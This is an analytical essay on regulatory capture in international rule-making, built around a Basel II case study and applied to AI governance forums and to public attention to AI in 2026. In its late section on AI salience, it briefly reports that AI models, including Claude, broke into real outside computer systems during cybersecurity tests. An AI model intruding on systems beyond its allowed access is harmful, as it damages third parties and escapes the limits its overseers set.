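Critics call such networks a global technocracy. Slaughter answers that the officials remain responsible to their own countries, and that many political systems deliberately keep central bankers away from everyday politics. She questions why the same officials should face tighter political control when they coordinate with foreigners. The legal scholar Martin Shapiro, whom Slaughter discusses, adds a reason to be wary of open participation. The outsiders with the most incentive to take part are "experts and enthusiasts", who represent the wider public no more than the officials do and may be less aware of the trade-offs.

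In AI, Kerry and colleagues make a similar case for distributed governance, in which many linked groups share the work, and they stress its speed. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process the following spring and finished its code of conduct before the end of 2023. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the EU did not adopt it until 2024. The comparison somewhat favors the G7, since a nonbinding code is easier to agree on than a law.

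Kerry and colleagues also think it sensible to start with a small group. Many of the leading developers are based in G7 countries, so the G7 governments have jurisdiction over them, and those governments are alike enough to agree. Other governments can adopt the results later. For instance, Japan raised AI with the G7's digital ministers in 2016, the work passed to the OECD, and the OECD's 2019 principles became the basis for a G20 declaration. Kerry and colleagues cite the internet as a precedent. It has no central governing body, and a non-profit corporation, ICANN, manages its domain name system with little government involvement. They add that the internet's engineers had to build in security and privacy afterwards, and that AI raises broader policy questions and needs wider participation.

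Defenders of expert networks do not argue for permanent secrecy. Kerry and colleagues want G7 work to reach more governments and outside groups, and want poorer countries to have better access to the bodies that write technical standards. Slaughter wants networks to hear from outsiders through established channels, provided that identifiable officials make the final decisions. Their disagreement with proceduralists is largely about timing. A government that joins after the experts have finished can endorse or refuse a text, but has little chance to rewrite it. By early 2025, 49 governments outside the G7 had joined the group that supports the Hiroshima code, after the G7 had settled the code's terms.

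The Brookings Institution, which published this work, receives donations from Meta and Microsoft and says that donations do not influence its findings. The arguments should be judged on their merits, but a reader who wants analysis of AI governance from people with no connection to the industry would need another source.

### Information capture and representational capture

The defence of expert networks depends on whose influence they exclude. A central banker may be independent of politicians but rely on banks for nearly every fact about banking. A central bank also usually works under a statute that the legislature can change, whereas Stewart notes that intergovernmental networks often have no charter. *Transnational bureaucratic politics* (Bach et al., 2016) describes specialised officials who often deal with each other with minimal supervision from ministers. That freedom would help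 an engineer resist a minister who was doing a manufacturer a favour, but it would also let the engineer adopt the manufacturer's view without anyone at home noticing.

Berman distinguishes two forms of capture, both usually legal. Information capture occurs when regulators depend on an industry's knowledge, and its one-sided information tilts the rules in its favour. Representational capture occurs when one side is heavily over-represented among the people the regulators hear from. A tyre committee could seat equal numbers of manufacturers and drivers and still suffer information capture if the manufacturers had run all the tests. It could also have excellent independent data but suffer representational capture if it heard only manufacturers' opinions about how to use the data.

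Open access does not reliably prevent representational capture. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, admits business associations and public interest groups as observers on the same terms, but Berman reports that industry groups vastly outnumber groups representing the public. Codex members argued for twenty years about labels on genetically modified food before the commission adopted the consumer position. Proceduralists can point out that consumers eventually won and would have had a harder time in a closed forum. But consumers had campaigned on the issue for those two decades, which also fits the view that openness needs demand to work.

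Technical expertise does not prevent capture either. The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) brought together drug regulators from the United States, the European Union and Japan with associations of companies that make patented medicines to write testing standards for new drugs. Regulators then applied the standards to generic copies as well, which Berman says experts consider unnecessary. This raised costs for generic manufacturers, who were not represented in the ICH. A later reform gave them some rights to participate, though not equal ones. The ICH had most of what defenders of networks ask for, including a small membership, expert officials and a technical task.

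Information capture is the harder problem for both accounts. Notice and comment can bring in outside information only if an outsider has it. A network of officials can exclude lobbyists from its meetings and still rely on figures that companies supplied beforehand. Independent testing would help in either case because it changes both what regulators know and whom they meet.

### Who prefers which kind of institution

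Miles Kahler and David Lake, in a chapter of Mattli and Woods's book, examine why governments choose one institutional form over another. They argue that interests already secure at home prefer informal networks. For example, a tyre maker on good terms with its transport ministry keeps its influence in an informal network, because that ministry and others like it still make the decision. A supranational body, with its own authority above the member states, might upset this arrangement, because the manufacturer and its opponents would both have to start again with new officials.

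If Kahler and Lake are right, networks may shield officials from domestic lobbies less than claimed, because a lobby may not need to reach the network's meetings if it has already shaped the positions officials bring to them. The secure interest could also be a group other than a business. Drivers' groups in a country with strict tyre laws, for example, might prefer a network for fear that a stronger international body would weaken those laws. Kahler and Lake do not offer supranational bodies as a cure. They find no built-in bias in them either way, so a world tyre agency might serve drivers or manufacturers, depending on who organised to influence it.

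Verdier (2012) explains informal networks by the kind of harm that crosses the border, not by anyone protecting a position at home. If a factory's waste damages only the country downstream, the upstream government has little reason of its own to act, and its neighbour will want a treaty. If the waste damages both countries, the upstream government wants to reduce it anyway, and informal cooperation is a natural result. On this account, we can infer little about who has captured whom from governments' choice of a network. Supporting Kahler and Lake in a particular case would require evidence that the secure interests asked for the informal option.

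### Evidence that would count against each account

All three accounts could explain a good rule from an open forum that the public watched closely. They differ most over forums that the public ignores.

| | Open forum that few outsiders use | Closed expert forum with little public attention |
|---|---|---|
| Proceduralists | Better rules, since officials must publish drafts and explain themselves | Neglect of weakly organised groups |
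| Defenders of expert networks | Delay, and more pressure from organised interests | Quick and technically sound rules |
| Mattli and Woods | De facto capture | Sustained capture |

If even one closed forum introduced notice, comment and reason-giving but went on writing rules that favoured the industry as much as before, it would refute the proceduralist claim that open procedure is enough, though not Stewart's weaker claim that it usually helps. Proceduralists could reply that the forum still lacked review by an independent tribunal, which would be fair for one or two cases. But very few global regulators have such review, so if proceduralists always gave this reply, their theory would apply to almost no existing institutions.

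Defenders of expert networks should worry about a technically strong, private committee that weakened its proposals after firms objected, even though no new evidence showed the proposals were wrong. Surviving drafts and minutes could show whether this happened. A weak final rule alone would not show it, because the experts might have wanted a weak rule from the start or had to compromise with each other.

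The strongest evidence against Mattli and Woods's account would be a closed committee that imposed substantial costs on powerful firms for the public's benefit, with no scandal or campaign behind the decision. This would directly contradict the claim that both conditions are necessary. A captured rule from an open forum with broad, well-informed demand would be weaker evidence, because the conditions can be necessary without being sufficient. If such rules were common, though, meeting both conditions would be of little use to the public.

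## The Basel II banking rules as a test

Between 1998 and 2004, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wrote Basel II, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold. The committee met in private but published its drafts and took comments from anyone, which makes it a good case for comparing the three accounts. Lall thinks the largest banks captured the committee. Other researchers have studied the same negotiations with different methods, and several find that the banks' influence was much more uneven.

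### How the rules work

Suppose a bank has lent $100 million, using $92 million from depositors and other lenders and $8 million from its shareholders. The shareholders' $8 million is its capital, although in practice capital also includes reserves and certain kinds of debt. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If they fail to repay $10 million, the loss uses up the shareholders' $8 million and leaves $2 million for depositors or taxpayers to bear.

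Banks usually want to hold less capital than regulators want them to. A profit of $1 million is a return of 12.5% on $8 million of capital, but 25% on $4 million. Debt is also cheaper than capital. Lall (2014), in *The Distributional Consequences of International Finance*, attributes this largely to tax advantages and implicit government guarantees.

Central bank governors from the Group of Ten, a group of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee in 1974. Its members come from central banks and supervisory agencies, and they decide unanimously. Their standards are not binding until a country adopts them, but Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) report in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* that more than 100 countries have written Basel II into law.

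The committee's first accord, in 1988, required capital of at least 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. A risk weight is the share of an asset that counts towards the total. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100% and a government bond could have a weight of 0%. For any one asset, then:

capital required = 8% × risk weight × value of the asset

These weights were crude. A loan to a very safe company needed as much capital as a loan to a shaky one, so a bank could earn more by choosing the riskiest borrowers in each category. Banks also moved loans off their books by securitisation (bundling loans such as mortgages and selling claims on the bundle in slices), but they often kept much of the risk.

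Basel II offered two main ways to set the risk weights. Under the standardised approach, they depended on grades from credit rating agencies. Under the advanced internal ratings-based approach, a bank used its own models to estimate how likely a borrower was to default, how much the borrower would owe at default, and what share of that debt the bank would lose. A formula turned these estimates into a capital requirement. Only banks with the money and staff to run such models could use this approach.

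In its 1999 draft, the committee proposed a weight of 20% for securitisation slices with the top credit rating, AAA. A bank with $100 million of them would have needed 8% × 20% × $100 million, or $1.6 million, of capital. Under the final accord, a bank on the internal ratings approach could use a weight of 7% for the safest of these slices, and so needed only $560,000. A bank on the standardised approach still needed $1.6 million. The weights for lower ratings also fell. The capital figures are calculated from the weights that Lall reports.

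| Rating of the slice | Weight in 1999 draft | Final weight, internal ratings approach | Capital per $100 million, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 20% | 7% | $1.6m → $0.56m |
| AA | 20% | 8% | $1.6m → $0.64m |
| A | 50% | 12% | $4.0m → $0.96m |
| BBB+ | 100% | 35% | $8.0m → $2.8m |

### Lall's reconstruction of the negotiations

In its first draft, published in June 1999, the committee said the new accord should keep the financial system safe, at least maintain the overall level of capital, improve competitive equality between banks, and deal with risk more comprehensively. These aims are valuable evidence because they predate the result.

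Lall used process tracing, which means reconstructing a sequence of events and checking whether each step a theory predicts took place. The material included committee papers, comment letters, press reports and interviews with former members.

The setting was closed in most respects. The committee met four times a year and kept no public record of who attended or what they discussed. Subcommittees did much of the technical work, often with industry experts. Developing countries had no seats. The committee answered only to the Group of Ten's central bank governors, eight of whom had at most a supporting role in supervising banks. Record-keeping has remained an issue, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended that one of the committee's American members clarify which Basel documents it must treat as official records.

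The Institute of International Finance (IIF), which later led the work on the debt principles, had much closer ties to the committee than other outsiders did. Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, the committee's longest-serving chairman, had helped found the IIF. William McDonough, who chaired the committee during most of the work on Basel II, had spent 22 years at a Chicago bank and was a close associate of the IIF's managing director.

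The IIF began pressing for banks to be allowed to use their own risk models in November 1997, ten months before the committee announced that it would revise the 1988 accord. Regulators were sceptical at first. Bank of England staff saw "significant hurdles", and two economists at the Federal Reserve found that large American banks' rating systems were far less advanced than people assumed. The committee's 1999 draft included only a few paragraphs on the idea. In mid-2000, however, the committee's working group on credit risk began informal work with the IIF, and the second draft, in January 2001, set out the internal ratings approach in detail.

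The IIF then listed seven areas in which the committee had adopted its recommendations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the IIF made the count itself and, as a lobby group, had good reason to show its members results. The list also doesn't show how many recommendations the committee turned down.

Most smaller banks realised what was happening only when they read the second draft. An executive at an association of American community banks told Lall that "we didn't get involved until quite a late stage". The central banks of India and China also objected that the rules suited large banks in rich countries. When five emerging economies protested at a private meeting in Cape Town in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to derail the process. The committee made only minor changes to the credit risk approaches between the second draft and the final accord of 2004.

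### What the impact studies projected

The committee had wanted to maintain the overall level of capital, but the projections suggest that it failed. In 2003 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an American supervisor, estimated that capital at American banks on the most advanced approach would fall by 18–29% on average. A later survey by American agencies, the fourth quantitative impact study, showed an average fall of 15.5% in required capital. In the fifth study, the Basel Committee projected falls of 7.1–26.7% for banks on the internal ratings approach and a rise of 1.7% for those on the standardised approach.

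Lall dates the fourth study to 2006, when the agencies published the results, but they had started it in October 2004. The fifth also came out in 2006. Both were therefore too late to inform the people who finished the accord in mid-2004, but the 2003 estimate came in time. The fifth study's figures compare approaches rather than bank sizes, so the 26.7% fall does not necessarily apply to the very largest banks. It is still fair to conclude that the accord favoured banks that could run their own models. Banks seem to have agreed. In a 2006 survey of more than 300 banks by the accountancy firm Ernst & Young, 75% expected Basel II to help the largest banks with the most advanced systems at the expense of others.

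### Capture or persuasion?

Lall's case is strong on two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The committee's own aims provide an account of the public interest, and the rules moved away from it in the direction large banks had asked for. It is less clear that lobbying caused the move. The 1988 weights were crude, and a regulator could honestly believe that a bank's own data would measure risk better. If the IIF persuaded the committee with sound evidence, it would have influenced the rules without capturing the committee.

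The committee's treatment of market risk is harder to defend in this way. Market risk is the danger that securities a bank holds will fall in price. In 1993 the committee proposed a standard method for calculating the capital needed to cover it. Banks wanted to use their own value-at-risk models, which estimate, for example, the loss a bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. The committee accepted the models in 1995, even though they had produced widely different capital charges for the same set of investments in its own tests.

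By early 1999, when the committee was drafting Basel II, there was more evidence against the models. Bankers Trust, an American bank, reported losses above its one-in-a-hundred figure on five days in a single quarter, and the IMF had just criticised the models for giving too little weight to extreme events. The committee kept them anyway. This technical committee had weakened a proposal after firms objected and then left it weak despite contrary evidence, which is close to the pattern that should worry defenders of expert networks. But the committee could have left it weak because it was reluctant to reopen finished work, even if firms had not lobbied again.

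The committee had given banks generous treatment on securities they held for trading, partly because the industry argued that these were easy to sell. One former member told Lall, "In good times, it's hard to go against the banks." The member was describing difficulty in resisting the industry, which is closer to capture than an honest technical mistake would be.

Lall also argues that Basel II helped to cause the financial crisis that began in 2007. European governments began to enforce the accord only that year, and the United States had not started by 2009, but Lall says that banks changed their behaviour in anticipation. The best evidence comes from Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that collapsed in 2007. Its risk-weighted assets almost halved when it adopted the internal ratings approach that June. The next month, its chief executive said it was raising its dividend because the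 Basel II process had left it with surplus capital. When it failed, its capital was about 2% of its total assets.

This is good evidence about one bank. The wider claim relies largely on the growth of mortgages and mortgage-backed securities after 2004, which coincided with a housing boom and low interest rates. The rules could have served large banks without causing the crisis, and the evidence that they served large banks is much stronger.

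### Why arriving first might matter

Mattli and Woods expect firms with better information to do well, and Lall explains how these firms turn information into rules. The best informed hear about a new project first, so they can take part while regulators are still deciding what to propose. By the time others get involved, the regulators already have a detailed draft. The longer they work on it, the more work they would have to discard to adopt an alternative.

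Lall limits this argument to agreements that do not need separate approval at home. A legislature may have to ratify a trade treaty, so a farming lobby that missed the negotiations can still ask legislators to vote it down. This threat gives negotiators a reason to consider farmers earlier. Community banks had no similar vote to influence. Officials whom legislatures seldom supervised closely wrote the technical standards for bank capital, so a group that missed the early drafting had little chance to change the standards later.

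In 2014 Lall developed the argument into what he calls technical elite network theory, which starts from regulators' personal contacts. Because finance is so technical, officials talk most often with the few people outside government who know as much as they do, and many of these work for the largest firms. Those people learn about the agenda early, sit on advisory panels and sometimes help draft the text. The resulting rules last because rewriting hundreds of pages of technical provisions would take too much work, and because the officials have no voters to punish them for ignoring a domestic group.

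The 2014 paper also tests the theory outside banking, using the International Accounting Standards Board, a private organisation that writes rules for company accounts. Large accountancy firms had long supplied many of its members and technical staff. The firms wanted companies to record financial instruments at current market prices, while many European banks preferred to use the original cost. Most outsiders learned of the board's plans from a 337-page draft in June 2002. The next year the French president, Jacques Chirac, wrote to the president of the European Commission to warn of the consequences, but the board made only minor changes.

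The board's standard had no legal force in the European Union until the Commission adopted it. In 2004 European banks, despite arriving late, persuaded the Commission to leave out the option to use market prices for everything. But businesses complained that the exception undermined a common standard, and a year later the Commission adopted a slightly modified version that allowed market prices in most circumstances. The ratification stage helped the latecomers only briefly, because the other companies had come to value having the same rules everywhere.

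Basel II also had a stage of this kind, since countries had to write it into their own rules. Goldbach, in a 2015 study of the negotiations, notes that the United States applied only some of the rules to some of its banks. Goldbach adds that latecomers had another opening because the committee needed unanimity, so a group that raised enough alarm at home could push its national regulator to withhold its agreement. Lall's distinction between agreements with and without ratification is therefore too sharp. A safer claim is that arriving first matters more when latecomers have fewer chances to block or amend the result.

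In 2009 Lall also predicted that the same advantages would prevent meaningful progress on the next accord, Basel III, which the committee negotiated after the crisis. The IIF did move early, and in 2010 it warned that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut economic output in the eurozone, the United States and Japan by 3.1% by 2015. The committee's own estimate was 0.38%. Regulators nevertheless raised the minimum for the strongest type of capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. Lall regards this as a victory for the banks because the new minimum was less than half the ratio that large banks had maintained before the crisis. It looks more like a partial failure of his prediction, since the minimum more than doubled, even though banks avoided a much larger increase and kept their internal models.

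### Access without influence

Kevin Young (2012) studied the same negotiations in *Transnational regulatory capture*, using archives and interviews with participants, and came to a different view. Young agrees that private lobbyists had unprecedented access to the people writing Basel II. But the access did not always bring influence, and lobbyists who did have influence sometimes made the rules stricter. Young thinks scholars have treated capture too much as all or nothing.

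Banks disagreed about how strict the rules should be, and some lobbied for stricter ones. Haselmann and colleagues report that smaller German and French banks, for example, supported tighter limits on internal models because they thought the models gave large banks an unfair advantage.

Young's earlier and broader study, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Young found that disagreements of this kind between businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded. Influence required several conditions at once, and that combination was fragile.

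This is a problem for Lall, whose main examples are all successes: internal ratings, market risk, securities held for trading, and securitisation. Tracing them can show how early access worked in those cases, but not how often firms had early access and failed. Without knowing that, one cannot treat early access as a reliable sign of capture. Young's comparison of campaigns is better suited to that question, but it does not refute Lall's account of how internal ratings got into the accord. A few wins on important provisions could also matter more than many defeats elsewhere.

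### Counting wins and losses

Goldbach tried to measure influence by comparing what groups asked for with the final text of Basel II. A group scored a win on an issue if it supported something the accord included. It scored a loss if it supported something the accord left out, or opposed something the accord included. The three most active groups fared as follows.

| Group | Accepted | Rejected | Share accepted |
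|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 28 | 17 | 62% |
| US regulators | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Transnational banks | 17 | 26 | 40% |

Transnational banks lost more often than they won, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they controlled everything. But these percentages give every issue the same weight. A bank might make ten requests, nine worth $10 million each and one worth $5 billion. If regulators grant only the largest, the bank's success rate is 10%, but it gets 98% of the money it wanted. Lobbyists can also lower their own success rate by asking for more than they expect to get.

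A win in this scheme need not result from lobbying either. If regulators and banks both wanted a provision, both would score a win when it passed, even if the banks had never contacted anyone. Goldbach supplements the counts with qualitative evidence and concludes that two kinds of coalition shaped Basel II at the same time. Politicians and firms from the same country worked together to protect national interests, while regulators and internationally active firms worked across borders for common rules.

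Haselmann and colleagues compared each national regulator's position with that of its national champion, meaning the country's largest bank. The committee does not publish its members' positions, but the trade magazine Risk.net reported many of them, apparently from leaks. The economists used these reports and other records to identify which regulators had opposed which proposals on 30 issues, eight from Basel II and 22 from Basel III.

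National champions opposed a proposal in 119 cases, and their regulators joined them in 36 of these, or about 30%. Regulators never opposed a proposal that their champion did not also oppose. Taken alone, that overlap makes the evidence of capture look stronger than it is, because it leaves out the 83 cases in which champions objected and their regulators did not.

Regulators behaved very differently depending on who would lose. When a proposal would hurt the home champion more than its foreign rivals, the regulator opposed it in 28 of 36 cases. When champions in all the countries were equally opposed, regulators joined them in only 8 of 83 cases. Regulators seem to have found it fairly easy to resist the biggest banks when they were united, which does not fit well with Lall's picture of large banks winning together, whatever their nationality.

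The data have two weaknesses. When the economists found no report of a regulator's position on a proposal, they recorded the regulator as not opposing it, so they may have missed some opposition. Most of the issues in the data also come from Basel III, which followed a financial crisis that gave regulators more reason to resist banks.

The comparison supports Lall in other ways. Small banks' views had no detectable effect on regulators, even in countries where small banks together had a larger share of the market. This weakens the argument that regulators were simply protecting their national economies. In a separate analysis of speeches from 2009 to 2016, central bankers who had worked at a large bank for more than five years were more likely to echo the national champion's position when champions disagreed. Haselmann and colleagues think capture is the most likely explanation, but accept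 that they cannot clearly rule out others.

They also found that the committee diluted 11 of the 30 proposals, counting long delays as dilution. The unanimity rule helps explain this, since any regulator that wanted to protect a national champion could hold up the rest. A single country can use the rule to weaken a good proposal, even though the rule also gives latecomers a chance to fix bad ones.

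### How to tell success from influence

Commain (2022), in *When Does Finance Win*, distinguishes influence from a favourable result. An interest group has influence only if the proposal changes in the direction the group wanted and the group's lobbying helped to cause the change. Commain applied this test to 29 issues in Basel III, comparing the committee's initial proposals with the final rules and then analysing which combinations of conditions accompanied success. Successful lobbying was based on strong collective action by financial groups, but it also depended on circumstances they could not control. The final rules included several demanding measures that the industry had strongly opposed.

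This definition is stricter than a count of wins, but it depends heavily on the starting point. Starting from the IIF's first proposals in 1997 suggests that the IIF had considerable influence on Basel II's treatment of internal ratings. A researcher who instead compared the January 2001 draft with the 2004 accord would find little change in that treatment and might conclude that the IIF had little influence, even though by 2001 it mostly needed the committee to keep the text as it was.

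Researchers disagree about Basel II partly because they measure different things. Lall follows particular provisions, starting before the first draft. Goldbach counts positions across the whole accord, and Haselmann and colleagues measure dilution after publication. Large banks may have shaped the central provision early, lost most of their other requests, and failed to stop many later proposals.

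A substantive disagreement remains about whether early access is enough for capture. Young's evidence suggests that it is not, as do the many rejected requests. Mattli and Woods's account fits this evidence fairly well, because a closed forum can make capture more likely without guaranteeing it. The strict proceduralist view fits less well, because the committee published drafts and invited comments, yet small banks and developing countries could not undo a decision it had in effect already made. Open consultation would have had to begin before the drafting to have a better chance of changing the outcome.

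### What carries over to AI

Like the Basel accords, the G7's AI code and the OECD's guidance can take effect without a vote in any parliament. The companies that know most about frontier models are likely to hear about a new project early. If they help shape the first draft of a code, other groups may be able to comment only on its details.

Some AI texts are easier to start again. A list of principles may run to a few pages, and the OECD revised its own five years after adopting them. Methods for testing models are more like the Basel rules, because they take months of technical work and few people can judge them. Lall's argument therefore applies better to the work of the institute network than to a declaration by heads of government. G7 leaders also answer to voters, unlike most members of the Basel Committee, although this is a weak check on capture if voters have never heard of the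 code.

AI texts may also be examined more closely than Basel II was when legislators take them up. Many countries copied the accord into national law because banks and regulators wanted common standards. The European Union instead put the OECD's definition of an AI system into a much longer law with its own obligations, and groups that had missed the OECD's work could lobby the legislators in Brussels. Groups don't get this second chance when a text is voluntary and no legislature takes it up.

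The evidence on national champions may be more relevant to AI than the story of a united banking lobby. Most frontier developers in G7 countries are American, so a strict common rule would fall much more heavily on one member's companies than on the others'. In Basel, regulators were most likely to object in this situation. If the same pattern holds, the main resistance to a demanding AI rule would come from the United States government, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was protecting its companies or had honest doubts about the rule.

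Researchers studying an AI code would also have less to measure. Anyone with the right data can calculate how much capital a change to a risk weight saves a bank, but there is no comparable figure for the effect of replacing "must" with "should" in an AI code. Researchers can compare successive drafts, though the first public draft may be too late a starting point, as 2001 would have been for studying internal ratings.

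## Does public attention to AI protect these forums?

Few people outside banking had heard of the Basel Committee while it was writing Basel II. AI gets much more public attention. By late 2026 several companies had admitted that their models had broken into outsiders' computer systems, and most Americans told pollsters that they wanted AI development to slow down or stop. Even if firms do best when nobody is watching, this attention may not protect the G7, the OECD and the institute network, because people can follow AI closely without paying attention to the forums that write its rules.

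### Why attention weakens business

Pepper Culpepper's book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* studies the rules on who can buy and control companies in Europe and Japan. Its closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), sums up the main finding: "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

Takeover rules are technical, and few voters follow them. A government that wants to change them needs people who understand them, and Morgan and Ibsen (2021) explain in *Quiet Politics and the power of business* that business has that expertise. So the government sets up a committee of experts. Culpepper (2021) notes in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that firms appoint many members of such committees, and that some members are company managers. No politician would gain votes by objecting, so the committee's bias towards business usually survives.

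A scandal changes politicians' incentives. Few people paid attention to conflicts of interest at accounting firms until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, uses the case to show how business loses control of a technical issue once voters care about it and parties and legislative committees take it up.

Public attention is scarce, however. Culpepper thinks that voters can discipline governments on only a few issues, which are not always the most important ones. Voters also have influence only when governments believe they are paying attention. If 80% of drivers want stricter tyre standards but ministers expect them to vote on fuel prices, tyre manufacturers can still get their way.

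### How long attention lasted after 2008

Pagliari (2013), in *Public Salience and International Financial Regulation*, measured attention by counting newspaper articles that mentioned derivatives, credit rating agencies or hedge funds in the United States, Britain, Germany and France. Before the financial crisis, coverage jumped several times, but rarely for more than three months. From 2008 to 2010, coverage was heavier and lasted much longer.

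International regulators had let all three sectors largely police themselves, and they kept to this approach when the crisis began in 2007. They endorsed direct regulation only after public attention jumped in late 2008. Pagliari attributes the change to elected officials in the United States and Europe, who had new reasons to demand tougher rules and intervened in the international agenda. If this is right, public attention can influence a committee that most of the public has never heard of.

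But the attention was poorly directed. Hedge funds had little to do with starting the crisis, yet they received much more coverage than rating agencies. Politicians also could not attract attention just by proposing rules. Before the crisis, newspapers ignored bills similar to the reforms that Congress later passed.

Public support for reform was not enough by itself. *Status quo conservatism, placation, or partisan division?* finds that Americans still supported stronger financial regulation after Congress had acted, yet the reforms were weaker than many scholars had expected. Culpepper's later research suggests that scandals add pressure for reform. In experiments that CORDIS describes in *The political and policy consequences of the financial crisis*, people who read news stories about bank scandals became markedly more likely to demand regulation. Culpepper thinks scandals also remind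 politicians of what the public wants.

### How much attention AI gets

Several such reminders came in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies issued an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Two days later Anthropic began disclosing cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. By 9 September it had disclosed four. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

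In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. The Center for AI Safety claimed in a headline in its *AI Safety Newsletter* that Coxon's resignation had drawn public attention to AI risk. The center wants people to take AI risk seriously, so polls are a better guide to public opinion.

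Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with randomly recruited samples and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. The table shows three of these surveys, along with an AP-NORC poll that Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

| Pollster and dates (2026) | US adults | Question | Negative answer | Positive or opposite answer |
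|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good? | More harm: 55% | More good: 34% |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | More concerned: 52% | More excited: 9% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | Is AI in the US developing too quickly or too slowly? | Too quickly: 64% | Too slowly: 8% |
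| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | Extremely bad: 17% | Extremely good: 2% |

Voters in both parties are worried about AI. In the Pew survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down.

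The summer's incidents may have made people think about AI more often, but it is less clear that they changed many people's opinions of it. In September, 53% of respondents told Quinnipiac that they expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, about the same as in March. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a sharper change, but YouGov surveys people who sign up for its panel, and Roser deliberately excluded polls that use this method.

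Voters also cared more about other issues than about AI. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters in the November 2026 midterm elections named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Gallup found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). Another pre-election survey put living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

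Culpepper's argument depends on what politicians believe about voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff, who advise politicians, to pick the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. The survey dates from April, before the intrusions and resignations, so the 6% may well have risen since. By May, Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* described AI safety as much more visible in Washington, and in November the center reported that the midterms had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation.

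Public attention to AI has most clearly affected data centres. Large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In July New York's governor ordered a one-year moratorium on new data centres above 50 megawatts, as Transformer reported in *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. People who live near a proposed data centre can complain to a politician who has the power to stop it. A code of conduct gives them no local project to oppose, and none of the three forums decides where data centres go.

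All these polls are American. American opinion matters a great deal because most frontier developers in G7 countries are American, but it is weak evidence of what voters in Japan or Germany expect from their negotiators.

### Is AI too prominent for quiet capture?

A company that secretly weakened an AI text in 2026 would take a bigger risk than a bank that had done the same to Basel II. If someone leaked the story, journalists would have readers for it, and politicians could appeal to a large majority who already distrust the industry. This is a good reason to think attention protects AI rules to some extent, but only if somebody notices the text.

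Public attention to AI can miss what these forums do, as coverage of the G7 summit at Evian in June 2026 shows. Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reported that the wars in Iran and Ukraine had dominated the summit, with AI left to the final day. Most of the article was about Europe's dependence on American technology. A week earlier, the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company had suspended them for everyone. The article reported that AI executives were meeting the leaders and that Europeans worried about losing access to the companies' models, but it did not mention the Hiroshima code, so readers would not have learned what the G7 had asked those companies to do.

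A researcher could apply Pagliari's method to the AI texts by counting the general newspaper articles each month that mention the Hiroshima code, the OECD's company guidance or the institute network's advice to evaluators. A much cruder check is to read the headlines and subheadings of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. In the twelve issues from 17 June to 24 November 2026, these covered open letters, data-centre protests, a White House accord with six companies and talks between the United States and China. None mentioned the G7, the OECD or the institute network, although the network finished its first guidance during that period. The articles themselves may have mentioned all three. Still, if the forums rarely make headlines in a specialist newsletter, they are unlikely to get much sustained coverage in ordinary newspapers.

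The attention also came late. The G7 finished its code in 2023, the OECD issued its company guidance in February 2026, and the network completed its guidance in July, the month the disclosures began. People who became alarmed in August can press for revisions, but they are in much the same position as the small banks that came late to Basel II.

Pagliari's findings are the best reason to think general public alarm could still help, because elected politicians may bring it into the forums. This is easiest at the G7, where the leaders themselves face elections. At the OECD, a minister would have to instruct officials and ambassadors. In the institute network, technical staff compare testing methods, and a politician can demand stronger AI rules without having a view on how to choose a benchmark.

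It is uncertain how long public alarm about AI will last. Morgan and Ibsen argue that political conflict makes an issue salient, and that no policy area is salient by nature. Culpepper partly disagrees, arguing that voters in most places reliably care about some issues, such as immigration and income tax. If AI becomes one of these issues, politicians will have a lasting reason to watch the forums. If it is more like derivatives before 2008, they could lose interest after three quiet months.

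### Could developers steer the alarm?

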